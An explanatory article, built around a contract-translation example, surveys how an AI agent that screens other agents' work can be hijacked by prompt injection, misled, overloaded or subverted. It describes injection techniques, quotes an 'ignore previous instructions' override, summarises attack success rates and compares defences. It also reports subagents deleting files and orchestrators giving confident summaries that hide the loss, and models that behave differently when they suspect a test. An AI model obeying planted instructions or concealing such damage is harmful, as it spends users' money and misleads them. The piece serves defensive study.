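# Can an agent that screens other agents' work be compromised, and how can the damage be limited?

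## What does a screening agent do, and what counts as compromising it?

A screening agent is an AI agent that stands between a user and AI agents run by other people. It chooses among those agents, checks the work they send back, or does both, and it may also pay for the work it accepts. Users want one because the other side may be careless or dishonest, and they can't inspect everything themselves. But the agents being screened can manipulate the screening agent, because it reads text that strangers wrote, and a language model can treat text it reads as an instruction.

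### Agents, tools and the context window

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, define an AI agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI models. At its centre is a large language model, a program trained to continue text. The model only produces text, but the software around it can act on that text. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, the software runs the matching function, called a tool, and returns the result to the model as more text. Some tools only fetch information, such as search results or the contents of a file. Others change something in the world by sending an email, running a command or making a payment. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier jobs that the software gives the model when they seem relevant.

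A run is therefore a loop. After the user states a task, the model picks a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next tool.

The model gets all its information about the current task from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The window contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the result of every tool call so far, all in one sequence. A web page the agent has just fetched is therefore in the same window as the instructions it is meant to carry out.

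### A contract to translate

A small firm wants a 40-page contract translated and will pay at most $200. It gives the job to its screening agent, which can read the firm's mailbox and spend from a wallet holding $10,000. Three third-party agents (agents that neither the firm nor the screening agent's operator runs) offer to do the work. One returns a file in which that agent's owner has hidden an instruction to send $5,000 to an outside account.

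The screening agent may have up to three jobs here. To choose a translator, it reads the offers, including their prices and self-descriptions, and picks one. To check the deliverable, it compares the translation with the original and gives a verdict. Someone then has to act on the verdict by forwarding the file to the firm's lawyer, paying $200 from the wallet, or releasing the money from escrow, where a neutral mechanism has locked it until a stated condition is met. The first two jobs require only the ability to read, but acting on the verdict requires tools that change things.

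A firm could give these jobs to separate agents, or leave the payment to a person. In the example, one agent does all of them. The firm intends to risk $200, but that limit appears only in its request. The agent's authority, meaning everything it can do with its tools, credentials, data access and spending power, covers the full $10,000 and every email in the mailbox.

### Prompt injection

The hidden line in the translator's file is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the hostile instruction, from indirect injection, where it arrives in a web page, email or document that the model is processing for someone else. Indirect injection is the main risk for a screening agent. According to *Who Is Your Agent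 Serving?* (2026), it is an attack because the instruction influences the agent although its source has no legitimate authority to direct it. The translator's right to send a file doesn't include authority to instruct the firm's agent.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. Its example is a screening system. A recruiter's software asks a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements, then pastes in the CV. One candidate has added invisible text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.

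Programmers have largely fixed a similar weakness in older software. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, for example, a surname, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the surname in a slot that the database can never interpret as a command. A language model has no such slot, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from other text. Developers can train a model to give priority to its real instructions, or put tags around outside text, and David C expects such measures to lower the odds of a successful attack. He doubts that they will ever prevent these attacks as reliably as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

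Attackers have also moved on from "ignore previous instructions". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that reads like a routine follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. One action item claims that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". OpenAI compares this to social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretences. The dishonest translator could similarly add a paragraph, in the style of the contract, stating that certified legal translations require a refundable $5,000 deposit with the notary before release.

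### Two senses of "trusted"

Whether a firm should trust its screening agent is an ambiguous question, because "trust" has two nearly opposite meanings in computer security. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces how they got mixed up. In the field's early years, a trusted component was one that everybody had to rely on and whose failure could break the security of the whole system. Gollmann summarises trusted components as "those that can hurt you". In the 1980s, components that came with evidence that this would not happen were called trustworthy. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, still defines "trustworthy" in a similar way, as worthy of being trusted to fulfil whatever critical requirements may be needed.

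So the screening agent becomes trusted in the old sense when the firm connects it to the mailbox and the wallet, even if nobody has tested it. Whether it is trustworthy is a separate question that has to be settled with evidence. The two are easy to confuse because calling an agent a checker makes it sound as if it has already passed a check.

Untrusted content is any text or data that an outsider could have written or altered. Most of it isn't malicious, and the two honest translators' files are as untrusted as the third. Signatures are only a partial help. *ROPE* (2026), which proposes a defence based on where data comes from, assumes that an attacker cannot forge a properly checked signature, though he can write any name he likes in the text itself. But the dishonest translator in the example can sign his own file, and the signature would then confirm that he sent it while the $5,000 instruction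 remained in the file.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers met the core of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the standard account, describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The compiler was stored in a system directory and kept usage statistics there, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

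Nobody had broken in, and the code did just what it was written to do. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence for the directory, and could not state which it was using for a given write. The user could not have written to the billing file himself, but he got the compiler to do it for him. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority on his behalf.

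Hardy also considers the obvious patches. The compiler could reject the billing file's name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to revise the program whenever a new one appeared. David C raises a similar objection to filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword the phrase endlessly. Hardy prefers a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would then have to supply a capability for his output file, and he would have had none for the billing file.

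The translator is in the same position as the Tymshare user. He can't access the wallet, but the screening agent can, and his file asks the agent to use it. The Tymshare user only supplied an awkward name, which left the compiler's program unchanged, whereas text in a context window can change which action the agent attempts. That is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can reduce the likelihood and impact of such attacks but not remove the flaw. His claim is about the model, so it doesn't rule out a remedy like Hardy's in the wallet, which would check the permission that comes with a request, regardless of why the agent made it.

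### Five ways to fail

Compromise requires an adversary who gets something he would not otherwise have had, so an agent that misjudges an honest translation has made a mistake but has not been compromised. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this precise for data leaks. It compares the real agent with a reference, which is the same agent doing the same task with no injection present. The real agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell apart two values of the user's data, he could also have told them apart in the reference run. The translator has to read the contract to translate it, so that leak doesn't count. But in the reference run he would see the same thing whatever was in the firm's mailbox, so the agent is insecure if his hidden text lets him tell one possible mailbox from another. The task itself determines what the attacker may learn,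 so no one has to list the permitted disclosures. The same comparison works informally for money, since the job includes paying $200 to the chosen translator but not paying $5,000 to anyone.

The failures differ in who the attacker is and in what he has to control.

The screening agent may be *hijacked by content*, meaning that it now follows an instruction that an attacker planted. In the example the attacker is the translator, but a losing bidder could put the same line in his self-description, and anyone who knows the firm's address could send it in a message, since the agent reads the firm's mail. The attacker only has to control some text that the agent will read. He needs no access to the channel between the user and the agent, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out. He also doesn't have to derail the task. *Agent-Sentry* (2026)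 counts it as a hijacking when the agent performs an unwanted action alongside the intended one. This is probably the worst version for the firm, because everything looks normal when the translation arrives and the translator gets his $200, but $5,000 has left the wallet as well.

The agent can also be *misled into a wrong verdict*. Suppose the translator hides no instructions in the work but submits a rough machine draft with a reversed liability clause, along with a certificate for proofreading that never took place. The agent accepts it. The agent is still doing the firm's job, but it has reached the wrong verdict because someone manipulated the evidence. The attacker is whoever gains from the verdict, and he must control the deliverable or some evidence about it, such as reviews. Kim and colleagues have a broader category, malicious data injection, for attacks that plant false values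 but no instructions. The direct loss is limited to what the verdict decides, here $200, though a reversed liability clause could cost far more later.

The line between these two failures is blurry. The candidate's CV produces a wrong verdict, but it does so through an instruction, so it counts as a hijacking. OpenAI's email justifies its instructions with a lie about authorization. A rough test is whether the false statements alone, without the instruction, would have led to the same action. The distinction matters because a defence against planted instructions may do nothing about lies that the agent believes. *ROPE*, for example, covers only harm done through a tool call, not replies that mislead the user.

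An attacker can also *overload or bypass* the agent, which leaves its judgement intact but keeps it from being properly exercised. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes one agent sending another output so long-winded that the receiver's standing instructions drop out of its context window. A translator might attempt this by attaching a thousand pages of annexes. He might also return one flawed draft after another until the checking has cost more than the translation. These attacks require control over the volume of material or the number of rounds. To bypass the agent, he needs a second route to the firm. He could email the file straight to an employee with a note that the screening agent has cleared it, and the firm might then rely on a check that nobody made. If the firm uses an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results,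 he could also try to have the file routed to an agent that does no checking.

*Passing an attack on to others* is a failure that may not harm the screening agent itself. In a variation of the example, the wallet belongs to a separate bookkeeping agent. The screening agent reads the translator's file, ignores the hidden line, finds the translation good and forwards it with an approval. The bookkeeping agent treats messages from the screening agent as orders, and this one contains the line about $5,000. Peters-Gill and colleagues call it boundary laundering when content that one agent handled as data reaches the next as a trusted instruction. Paul and Nandy describe a variant in which the checking agent does fall for the injection and issues a tainted approval, which an orchestrator forwards without reviewing it. The attacker is still the translator, who must control text that survives the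 screening and benefits from knowing that a later agent has money. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents of Chaos* that an attack can be planted and triggered at different times and in different components, so a log of the screening agent's own actions might show nothing wrong.

In all these cases the attacker works from outside, mostly by sending text. The remaining possibility is that someone has *subverted the agent through its own software or operator*, by controlling its code, model, stored memory or connection. The attacker may be the company that runs the screening agent, one of its employees, the supplier of a code library, or whoever runs an API router, a service that relays traffic between an agent and the provider of its model. A poisoned tool can fall into either category. An agent that obeys hostile text in the tool's description has been hijacked, while hostile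 code inside the tool counts as subversion because it takes effect without having to persuade the model.

Work on prompt injection tends to leave out this attacker. *Agent-Sentry* assumes that the agent's software, standing instructions, model and user are trustworthy, and puts network tampering out of scope. Kim and colleagues include an internal adversary and rate him as the most severe threat but a less practical one, because he needs so much access. That seems right for an agent that a firm builds and runs itself, but it is less convincing for one that the firm rents, because the operator already has the access. He could profit without stealing the $10,000, by taking a commission from one of the three translators and having the agent find, job after job, that this translator's offer is the best.

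## Can the work it inspects take control of the screening agent?

The work can take control of the screening agent because the model that judges it also chooses the next tool call, and the work is part of the text the model uses to make that choice. The software marks where the operator's instructions, the user's request and each tool result begin, and developers train models to give them priority in that order, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. But the markers are themselves tokens in the context window, and nothing enforces the order, so a sentence in the translator's file can still change what the model writes next.

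### From delivery to payment

In the contract example, a successful attack would run like this:

1. The translator sends the file. He has put the instruction in invisible text, so an employee who opens the file sees only a translation.
2. The screening agent calls its file-reading tool. The tool extracts all the text, including the hidden passage, and the software adds it to the context window as a tool result.
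3. The model produces its next piece of output. After an honest file, this would probably be a call to open the original contract, or a comparison of the first clauses. But the window now also contains a passage that presents a $5,000 payment as part of the job, which makes a payment call more likely.
4. If the model writes that call, the software checks that the format is correct and that the tool exists. It then runs the call with the agent's own credentials, and the wallet pays because the agent has permission to spend.
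5. The software adds the receipt to the window. The model then compares the documents, approves the translation and reports to the firm.

The attacker only has to influence the model at the third step. The rest is ordinary software working as its programmers intended, as it was at Tymshare.

One way to make the payment call more likely is to make it look necessary for the user's task. In tests at Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that their strongest automated attacker did this better than weaker ones. For example, an attacker could claim in the translator's file that the agent needs a reference number to verify the translation, and that the notary issues the number once the deposit arrives.

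Other attackers imitate the structure of the context window. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attempts from a public contest into 27 strategies. Text that posed as the model's reasoning had the highest success rate, and text that imitated the markers between parts of the window worked comparatively well against both the GPT and the Claude models. Imitating the markers would not work if the boundaries between those parts were enforced.

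In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message to the user gave no sign of it, and thousands of attacks met that condition. In the translator's case, the log of tool calls would still show the $5,000 payment. But Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are too long and complex for most people to inspect, so the firm might first learn of the payment from its bank statement.

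### Why a warning gives no guarantee

One remedy is to tell the model, in the operator's instructions, that deliverables are only data and that it must ignore any instructions in them. This helps, but how much depends on the wording. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, hid one of two instructions in a web page and asked a simple agent to summarise the page, 50 times for each version of the operator's instructions. One hidden instruction was meant to change how the agent behaved, for example by making it imitate a duck, and the other to give it a new role, such as sports analyst.

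With no safeguard, the two attacks succeeded in 90% and 98% of trials. Listing things the agent must not do brought no real improvement, with rates of 100% and 94%. Warning the agent to expect attacks reduced both rates to 64%. Strictly defining the agent's role reduced the rate to 0% for the first attack but 36% for the second. The best version combined the list of prohibitions with a specific step for the agent to take in response, reducing the rates to 4% and 0%.

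Qiao and colleagues got the last result, which looks close to a solution, against a fixed and rather crude attack text. An attacker who knew or guessed the new wording could write a text to get around it. The warning makes the payment call less likely, but it is just more text in the same window, and the translator's text makes the call more likely again. The operator has to choose one wording before seeing the attack, while the attacker can try any number of passages against it, and nobody can test them all.

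Training has the same limitation, although it works much better than a warning. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks the developers' training has made these attacks much harder to pull off. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out that someone with a more sophisticated approach would succeed. If those attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks, 6,000 failures would put the true success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But attackers don't pick their texts at random, and the next one may use a method that none of the 6,000 tried.

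### Fourteen routes into a team of six

Paul and Nandy measured how well attacks work when several agents share a job. They built a system that uses six agents to analyse company filings: an orchestrator and five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The compliance agent resembles a screening agent because it checks the others' results against regulations. Every agent had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

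Paul and Nandy then tried 14 attack routes with 50 payloads, or attack texts, for each. Two security researchers wrote the first payloads by hand, and templates turned these into variants. When a payload failed, the researchers revised it to get past the standing instructions. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one attack.

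Direct injection, through the user's own input, succeeded in 19% of attempts across three routes. Injection through tool outputs succeeded in 43% across four routes. Poisoned documents, the closest match to the translator's file, had the highest rate of all at 48%. Injection through messages between agents succeeded in 31% across four routes, including instructions that a compromised agent places in its output (36%) and messages formatted to look as if they came from the system (34%). The last three routes worked through the orchestrator, for example by having it send a task to an agent without the relevant safeguards, and succeeded in 28% of attempts.

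Paul and Nandy attribute the low rate for direct injection partly to system prompts, which already give some protection against this familiar attack. Malicious instructions are easier to hide in a document because it contains so much other text. This is a problem for a screening agent, whose whole job is to read outside documents.

They then tested four defences. The first signs every message between agents and records its provenance, though a signature only proves who sent a message. The second is a sanitiser at each agent's boundary, which checks the text's format and length and runs a detector for instructions. The third limits each agent to the tools its role requires and enforces the limit outside the model. The fourth is a monitor that flags unusual communication patterns. The success rates with each defence were as follows.

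| Defence | Direct | Tool outputs | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitiser | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Communication monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four together | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Message signing gave no protection against attacks in tool outputs, because it covers only messages between the six agents and not documents from outside. The sanitiser helped most against these attacks, although its detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text.

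The limits on tools blocked every attempt in the test to use a tool outside an agent's role, but 34% of the tool-output attacks still succeeded. Those attacks presumably did their damage without a forbidden tool, by corrupting a result or bypassing a compliance check. In the translation example, such a limit wouldn't prevent the theft, because the screening agent has the wallet for a legitimate reason.

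Paul and Nandy state that the four defences together reduce the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the second figure doesn't match their table. Weighting each category by its number of routes gives the stated 31.2% for the baseline, but (3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2% for the combined defences. They may have used a different weighting without explaining it, or made a mistake. The discrepancy is small and doesn't change the ranking of the defences.

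A more serious limitation is that Paul and Nandy used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all several generations old by late 2026. For each route they reported the highest rate among the three, so the table gives a worst case that may not describe any single system.

Paul and Nandy also refined their payloads against the standing instructions but not against the four defences. The 4.6% for tool outputs is therefore the rate for an attacker who has not encountered the sanitiser, and they concede that adaptive attackers may do better. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks raised success rates against twelve published defences from almost zero to over 90%. The table is probably more useful for showing which defence covers which route than for estimating the success rates an agent would face today.

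### What the public contest found

Newer models do much better, but none resisted every attack in a contest that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several large AI developers and government institutes from the UK and the US. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against agents running on 13 frontier models, the most capable at the time, and that 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

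Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, which a translator would have to guess. But the rates also include beginners' failures, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate share of the successes. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often attacks succeed in real use.

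The number of successful attacks also kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. If participants had been running out of ideas or there had been only a few weaknesses to find, the increase should have slowed.

Attacks also carried over between models, mainly from more resistant models to weaker ones. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A translator who doesn't know which model the firm uses would do best to develop his attack on the most resistant model he can get.

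### What happens with repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again, with a revised file or a new bid under another name. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark, a single very strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and a hundred in 63%. Independent attempts would have given about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

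So the risk rises quickly at first, but then more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because attacks succeed after a few attempts in some scenarios and need many more in others. If so, a particular screening agent may be much easier or harder to hijack than the average rate suggests.

The 4.7% rate is also about nine times the same model's rate in the public contest. The benchmark used stronger attacks, and its scenarios may have differed too.

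### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, with rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the best results have improved a lot. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives July figures for a Gray Swan benchmark that allows the attacker 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 tests of agents that use a web browser. Schneier still considers prevention impossible in the general case.

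Anthropic has since reported further progress in its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

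Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both models expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model resists injections better when a scenario looks like a test, the low injection success rates in system cards will understate how often injections succeed in real use.

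Developers are also hard to compare. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent, some of them with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for known attacks on one kind, and Google no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

A low attack success rate on one benchmark may not carry over to a screening agent's work. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested conditions closer to that work by planting attacks in synthetic documents for inspection, procurement and compliance tasks. Three small open models followed the planted text in more than 83% of cases and GPT-4o in 55.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 followed it in 10.7% of cases on average, although Schneier gives only 5.9% for the same model after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark.

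Sonnet 5 resisted every attempt to override its instructions outright. Attacks that aimed to leak data, suppress information or break the required output format succeeded at most 5% of the time. Since the average success rate against Sonnet 5 is higher than any of these rates, other types of attack must have worked considerably more often.

The strongest evidence that low scores partly reflect weak attackers comes from Kurakin and colleagues. They argue that older benchmarks look solved because they use fixed attack texts, which recent models resist, and that even the contest is close to looking solved. Recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fall for fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from it. Kurakin and colleagues therefore built an adaptive attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents write candidate texts, see how the target model responds, and share notes and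 scores. Together they get up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, they have to make the target call a specific tool, unrelated to the user's request, with the right arguments.

This attacker succeeded in 99% of scenarios against three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Against Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most robust model in the test, it succeeded in 34% of scenarios, and in 13% within the first 150 tries. The attacker's agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When Kurakin and colleagues used older Gemini Flash models for the agents instead, no attack on Argon succeeded within 150 tries, so a test of that length with only the weaker attackers would have missed Argon's vulnerability.

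The study probably overstates the risk to the firm's wallet, for two reasons. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models. They also chose mostly harmless target actions, such as logging a health reading, to test whether the model follows planted instructions at all. A model might log the reading but refuse to send $5,000 to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful result. That is a fair point about file operations, but it applies less to a theft that takes only one large payment.

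The automated attacker also saw the result of every try, which a translator would not. But he could rehearse by renting access to several commercial models, building an imitation of the firm's screening agent around each, and revising his file until it triggered the payment call. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. Those reruns used identical scenarios, so a rehearsed file would probably do worse against the real agent, but the translator might need only one delivery to find out whether it worked.

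## Can it be fooled or overloaded without being hijacked?

A screening agent can ignore every planted instruction and still hire the wrong translator, believe the wrong report, or run out of time before it reaches a verdict.

### Choosing among sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft directly tested how agents choose among other people's agents. They built a simulated market in which buyers' agents ordered restaurant meals or hired contractors. A buyer's agent searched a catalogue, asked sellers' agents about prices and features, received their offers and paid for one. The market had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. An order that met every requirement was worth twice its average price to the buyer, who gained that value minus the price paid. An order that missed any requirement was worth nothing, so the buyer lost the money.

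The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and on three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B. These models are all old by late 2026, so the behaviors the experiments revealed matter more than the exact rates.

The agents' strongest tendency was to take the first offer. They accepted it in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but this doesn't fit all their data. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

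An agent loses nothing by taking the first offer if the offers are equally good. But sellers who notice the habit will gain more from answering quickly than from improving their work, and the dishonest translator could win the contract by replying within a second, without making any false claim. A simple remedy may be to have ordinary software hold all the offers until a deadline and then show them to the agent together. This would probably remove much of the advantage of answering first, because when three identical businesses appeared together in a list of search results, the stronger models chose almost evenly among them, whatever their order.

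The buyers' total gain also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few sellers, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't do better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a long list brings in more unsuitable sellers, whose offers fill the context window and sometimes arrive first. A translator could exploit this by entering dozens of bids under different names.

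In another experiment, sellers put manipulative text in their own descriptions. Some claimed fake awards, invented reviews and customer numbers, or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injections, which either ordered agents to choose the seller or posed as an emergency alert about its competitors. Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the injections often redirected every payment to the manipulative seller.

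Those redirected payments were hijackings, but the same three models also paid the manipulator more when it used only false advertising, without any instructions. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were particularly easy to sway with fake credentials and false claims of popularity. Resisting manipulation and choosing well seem to be separate abilities, since no seller could manipulate Sonnet 4.5, yet it was one of the two models most likely to take the first offer without comparing it with others.

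### Whose report the agent believes

Once the work is under way, a screening agent may have to decide which of several conflicting reports to believe. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* using orchestrators, which are agents that delegate parts of a job to subagents. The orchestrators could not access the user's files directly and had to work through four subagents.

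Each of the 30 scenarios contained a danger, such as a clean-up program that deletes too much or a web page with a planted instruction. Mao and colleagues secretly gave one of the four subagents a risky goal, either to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or gain control over the work. The other three were supposed to serve the user. Each subagent had a label giving its model, its tier (frontier or cheaper) or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. The label could be true, false or hidden from the orchestrator. Some tasks let the orchestrator consult as few subagents as it liked, while others required exactly two or all four.

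Each scenario had 63 variants, which made 1,890 tasks in total. Mao and colleagues ran them on eight fairly recent models from the GPT, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax families, using three harnesses (the software that connects an orchestrator to its subagents). They tested 16 combinations of model and harness and obtained 27,826 valid runs. A language model judged the runs, and in a sample of 96 it agreed with human experts on the study's main measure 92.7% of the time.

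That measure is how often the orchestrator still acted on the risky subagent's response after evidence from another subagent had contradicted it. It averaged 72.0% and ranged from 48.0% to 100%. It covers only runs in which a contradiction arrived, so it doesn't show that 72% of all runs went wrong. When the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, it received no evidence against any response in 73.2% of tasks. The average gives all 16 systems equal weight, regardless of how many contradictions each received. Kimi K2.6 had the 100% rate but one of the lowest scores for harm at the end of a run, so acting on a risky response often did no lasting damage.

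Consulting more subagents gave only limited protection. In tasks where at least one response was unsafe, consulting all four reduced the share in which the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the danger spread fell by only five percentage points. The extra subagents brought more evidence both for and against the risky response. When all four were consulted, a safer response was available in 84.0% of the tasks where one subagent recommended something dangerous, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

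When all four subagents had responded and the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, the danger still spread in 13.4% of tasks. When the correction came after the first action, it spread in 56.5%. This is a reason for the firm to finish every check before anyone forwards the file or pays for it.

When Mao and colleagues reversed the labels showing which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. The share in which the risky subagent received work rose from 62.3% to 77.7%, and the share in which its response determined what was done rose from 18.1% to 25.3%. The first increase is probably not the one to rely on, because it is hard to see how the subagent could receive work in 62.3% of tasks while the orchestrator obtained its response in only 25.9%. In the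 paper's printed examples, the models changed along with the labels, which may account for part of the effect. Still, the owner of a third-party agent writes its label and can claim that it runs on any model.

One run shows how a second check can fail without any misleading label. A user asked for Python advice from a web page that contained an instruction to delete a file. MiniMax M3 was the orchestrator, and its four subagents all ran on MiniMax M2.5 with their identities hidden. The first subagent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the advice. The orchestrator then asked a second subagent to verify the result. The second subagent fetched the page again, confirmed the title, the headings and all nine topics, and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports and gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the missing file.

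Only one subagent in each task had a risky goal, so at least one of these two deletions came from an agent that was supposed to serve the user. The orchestrator never deleted anything. It asked for a second opinion, but from an agent with the same model, the same ability to delete files and the same poisoned page. The second subagent also checked only whether the summary matched the page, and the summary did match.

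Mao and colleagues tested three remedies with MiniMax M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores across the three harnesses, but harm at the end of the run, probably the score that matters most to a user, got slightly worse in two harnesses. Proving that the labels were genuine increased this harm in every harness, though only marginally in one. The orchestrator can learn from a verified label which model a subagent runs on, but not whether its advice is sound. Requiring a check before every change to the workspace had mixed results and, in one harness, increased the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

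### Detectors and firewalls

Another approach is to have a detector inspect the content before the screening agent reads it. The detector is a classifier or language model that labels content as safe or malicious. A classifier gives each text a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest work. A language model can take the task into account. For example, a request for a deposit is normal in an invoice but suspicious in a translated contract.

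Most detectors of this kind look for planted instructions, so the firm still needs someone to check the translation itself.

Some systems clean the text instead of just labelling it. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed two filters, which they call firewalls, between an agent and its tools. One removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to a tool. The other, the sanitiser, is a language model that receives the user's task and the tool's output, then passes the agent only a rewritten version of the output, without anything that looks like an injection.

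Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the sanitiser on four public benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent, and compared it with other defences, including an ordinary detector.

| Benchmark and measure | No defence | Detector | Sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 57.7% | 8.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | 83.0% | 41.5% | 74.1% |
| τ-bench: successful attacks | 56.1% | 0% | 0% |
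| τ-bench: tasks completed without an attack | 51.7% | 6.9% | 59.1% |
| InjecAgent: successful basic attacks | 8.3% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench: successful attacks | 68.8% | not reported | 16.3% |

The detector stopped every attack on τ-bench, but the agent could then complete hardly any tasks. A screening agent that rejected everything would be just as secure. The sanitiser did much better on both counts, though 16.3% of attacks on Agent Security Bench still succeeded, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues overstate its security when they call it perfect across all four benchmarks. They attribute the remaining attacks to tools that do nothing visibly harmful but whose use the benchmark always counts as an attack.

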